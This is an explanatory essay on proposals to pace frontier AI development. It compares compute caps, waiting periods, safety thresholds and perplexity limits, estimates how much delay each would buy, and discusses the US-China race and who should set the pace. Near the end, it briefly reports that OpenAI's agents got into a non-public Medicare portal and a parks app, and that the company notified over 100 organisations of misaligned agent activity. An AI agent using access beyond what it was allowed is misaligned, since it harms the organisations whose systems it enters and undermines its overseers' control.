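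How much a compute cap slows progress depends on how heavily AI research relies on chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of AI time horizons. But the model excludes explosive progress from better software alone, one of the main dangers that slowing development is meant to prevent.

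*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to examine whether safety research should take computing power from customers instead of from capability research. Customers would get a worse service for a while. In the main version of the model, taking computing power from customers early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger is lower. Cutting capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point. This challenges Dean and Larsen, whose cap gives customers more computing power. But Gan's result depends on how quickly extra computing power produces useful safety knowledge, which nobody has measured well.

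### Safety thresholds

Amodei's fifth principle would slow only developers whose safeguards had fallen behind. A company would need matching improvements in safety and security to train or deploy a model beyond a certain level of capability. This is fairer than a waiting period or a cap, which slows a careful company as much as a careless one. It also gives developers a commercial reason to invest in safety.

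To enforce a safety threshold, a regulator would have to measure how dangerous a model could be and how well its safeguards work, then judge whether those safeguards are good enough. Lifland and colleagues consider a limit on total risk the ideal system if governments can run it competently, and offer "less than 1% existential risk per month" as an example. A developer that used the whole allowance every month would have about an 11 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a year, which few voters would knowingly accept. No existing test can measure risk that precisely, so an auditor could not reliably tell a 1 per cent risk from a 3 per cent risk.

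Westover argues that rules of this kind would fail at present. Nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve. The likely result would be official approval of the same dangerous activity. Rules that only block dangerous deployments would also not stop thieves from stealing a company's algorithms before it has built a dangerous model. Developers might also avoid tests in which their models could behave badly, as developers might under the Sanders bill.

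Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a limit that is easier to measure. Developers would agree not to go beyond certain levels of perplexity and other measures until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so more capable models usually score lower. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think such a limit would help but prefer other methods. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses progress made after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues add that developers could game it, for example by building a very capable model that is bad at one trivial part of the prediction task.

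These criticisms suggest relying mainly on a compute cap or a waiting period for now, and reserving the power to block particular models. Westover wants immediate limits on AI research while scientists develop better ways to assess risk. Lifland still supports giving the government power to block models, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the risks. In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect later.

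### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project estimates these delays by simulating how AI research speeds up as models do more of the work. Its estimates for waiting periods and Anthropic's training delay appeared on 1 December in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). The estimate for a cap comes from the project's own edition of the compute proposal, where Larsen and Dean call the estimate rough.

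| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Wait of 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
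| Cap of 15 per cent on capability research | The "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself | About a year |

The figures for waiting periods are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model, however small. The second assumption is generous, because Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. The six-week delay has so little effect because the company's other research continues, although Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the effect.

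A wait delays the later milestone by more than its own length because it slows every round of improvement. A toy model shows why. Let *A* be the ability of the best model, and suppose that research improves it in proportion to the ability of the model that researchers use. Without a wait, ability grows exponentially at a rate *r*. With a wait of *d* years, researchers use the model from *d* years ago, so

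dA/dt = r × A(t − d).

If ability then grows steadily at a new rate *g*, substituting A = e^(gt) gives

g = r × e^(−gd).

If *r* is 1 per year and *d* is 0.2 years (2.4 months), then *g* is about 0.84 per year. Ability would take about 3.55 years to grow 20-fold, compared with 3 years without the wait. The 2.4-month wait therefore causes a delay of more than 6 months, whereas a single postponement of the same length would cause a delay of at most 2.4 months.

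The same wait has a proportionally larger effect when progress is fast. With *r* = 4, three e-foldings would take 9 months without the wait and nearly 15 with it. The added time is similar, but it lengthens the period by more than 60 per cent instead of 18. This is what Amodei means when he compares the wait to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reaction. The toy model leaves out human researchers and new chips, so a real wait would probably have less effect.

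In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's simulation separately and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are this small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They point out that this falls far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. If the delay kept growing in proportion to the wait, delaying the automation of white-collar work by a year would take a wait of about seven months, close to the six months Westover suggests and the nine in the August proposal.

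All these numbers depend on the assumptions of one simulation. The variant by ronbodkin assumes that AI improves more slowly at judging which research results will matter in the real world. This moves the projected automation of white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029, a much longer delay than any of the waits would cause. The estimated delays are probably more reliable than the dates, because in the toy model the added time depends mainly on the length of the wait and the number of e-foldings still to come, and much less on how fast those e-foldings would otherwise happen.

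### Does it work without China?

Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. He wants coordination with China, but his outline for a law does not depend on it. Lifland disagrees because he expects making superintelligence safe to take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing to China.

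Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A waiting period that delayed them by 3.5 to 5 months would fit within that lead, but a compute cap that delayed them by a year would probably use it up if China continued at full speed. However, Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, which train their models partly on the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms.

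In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a study for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that computing power matters more than a lead of a few months. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes the American developer's research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, so it could slow down and still keep up. Developers might give up little by slowing down, because accidents have already forced OpenAI to pause training and cancel a release. Slowing down would also give them time to protect their models from spies, who could otherwise erase a lead overnight.

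The argument is good for moderate pacing but weaker for a strict cap. Suppose that a Chinese developer spent 64 per cent of its computing power on capability research, as in Dean and Larsen's example, and that an American developer with 3.5 times as much computing power obeyed a cap of 15 per cent. The American developer would have only about four-fifths as much for this research as the Chinese one. At 20 per cent it would have slightly more. The American advantage in computing power would also shrink if export controls on chips failed or if China pooled its computing power, two objections that Parrack considers.

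Neither the American nor the Chinese government has embraced pacing. In September President Trump told reporters that he wanted to keep the American lead over China, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the developers' warnings as fearmongering, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. The two countries have since taken a smaller step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Carlsmith is more hopeful about restraint within one country than between countries, although he is fairly pessimistic about both. That favours starting with a domestic slowdown shorter than the American lead, and lengthening it if China agrees to slow down too.

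### Who should set the pace?

Many people distrust the proposal because it came from Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. When he called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), in National Review, described a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside the company.

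Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the charge most fully. He thinks Amodei is sincere but that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to go public. The government would require rivals to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. If they earn a fifth of what the company's staff earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company. He thinks bank examiners can work inside banks only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

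Karpf wrote before Amodei's second essay, which answers some of his points by proposing legal duties for every frontier developer and keeping companies liable for harm. A waiting period would also do the most harm to the companies that gain most from using their own models in research. METR's findings on how much AI has sped up Anthropic's work suggest that Anthropic is one of them. But if every developer waits equally long, the leader stays ahead. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day the essay came out, a weak sign that investors did not expect the essay's plans to hurt the company much.

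The more important question is the one in Karpf's title. The length of a wait depends on how much risk people should accept in return for earlier medical and economic benefits, and AI companies have no special authority to decide that. Engineers can estimate what a 60-day wait would achieve, but elected legislators should decide whether that is enough, and they would need advisers who do not hope to work for a developer. Amodei's outline allows for this by letting an agency lengthen the wait, but an agency influenced by the industry could leave it at the minimum.

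Competition law is another reason for the government to set the pace. Agreements between competitors to hold back a better product are suspect under antitrust law because they can harm customers and protect the companies' own profits. The support that rival executives gave Amodei in September does not prove they had agreed to anything, and companies can slow down separately for their own reasons. But to slow down by agreement, they would have to discuss exact limits with one another, which could expose them to a legal challenge.

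In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. If a statute set the same waiting period for all companies, they would not have to agree on anything among themselves.

### Risks that slowing leaves untouched

Pacing development, like pausing it, does nothing about the models people already have. A criminal who has found a way round a model's safeguards can keep using that model while the next one is delayed, and existing models can keep misbehaving. According to Parrack, OpenAI's agents got into a non-public portal for Medicare statistics and an Australian parks app, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' misaligned activity.

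A compute cap could increase misuse, since it encourages developers to sell more access to their current models. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent, and the share that runs misuse filters rises from 4 to 11 per cent. But more computing power does not help a filter that attackers know how to evade. Anthropic has decided to hold back new releases until its filters improve, which deals with this risk more directly than its 14-day wait.

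A wait of 60 to 90 days would also give workers little extra time to adjust. If Lifland's estimates are right, it would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by less than half a year, which is less time than most retraining courses take.
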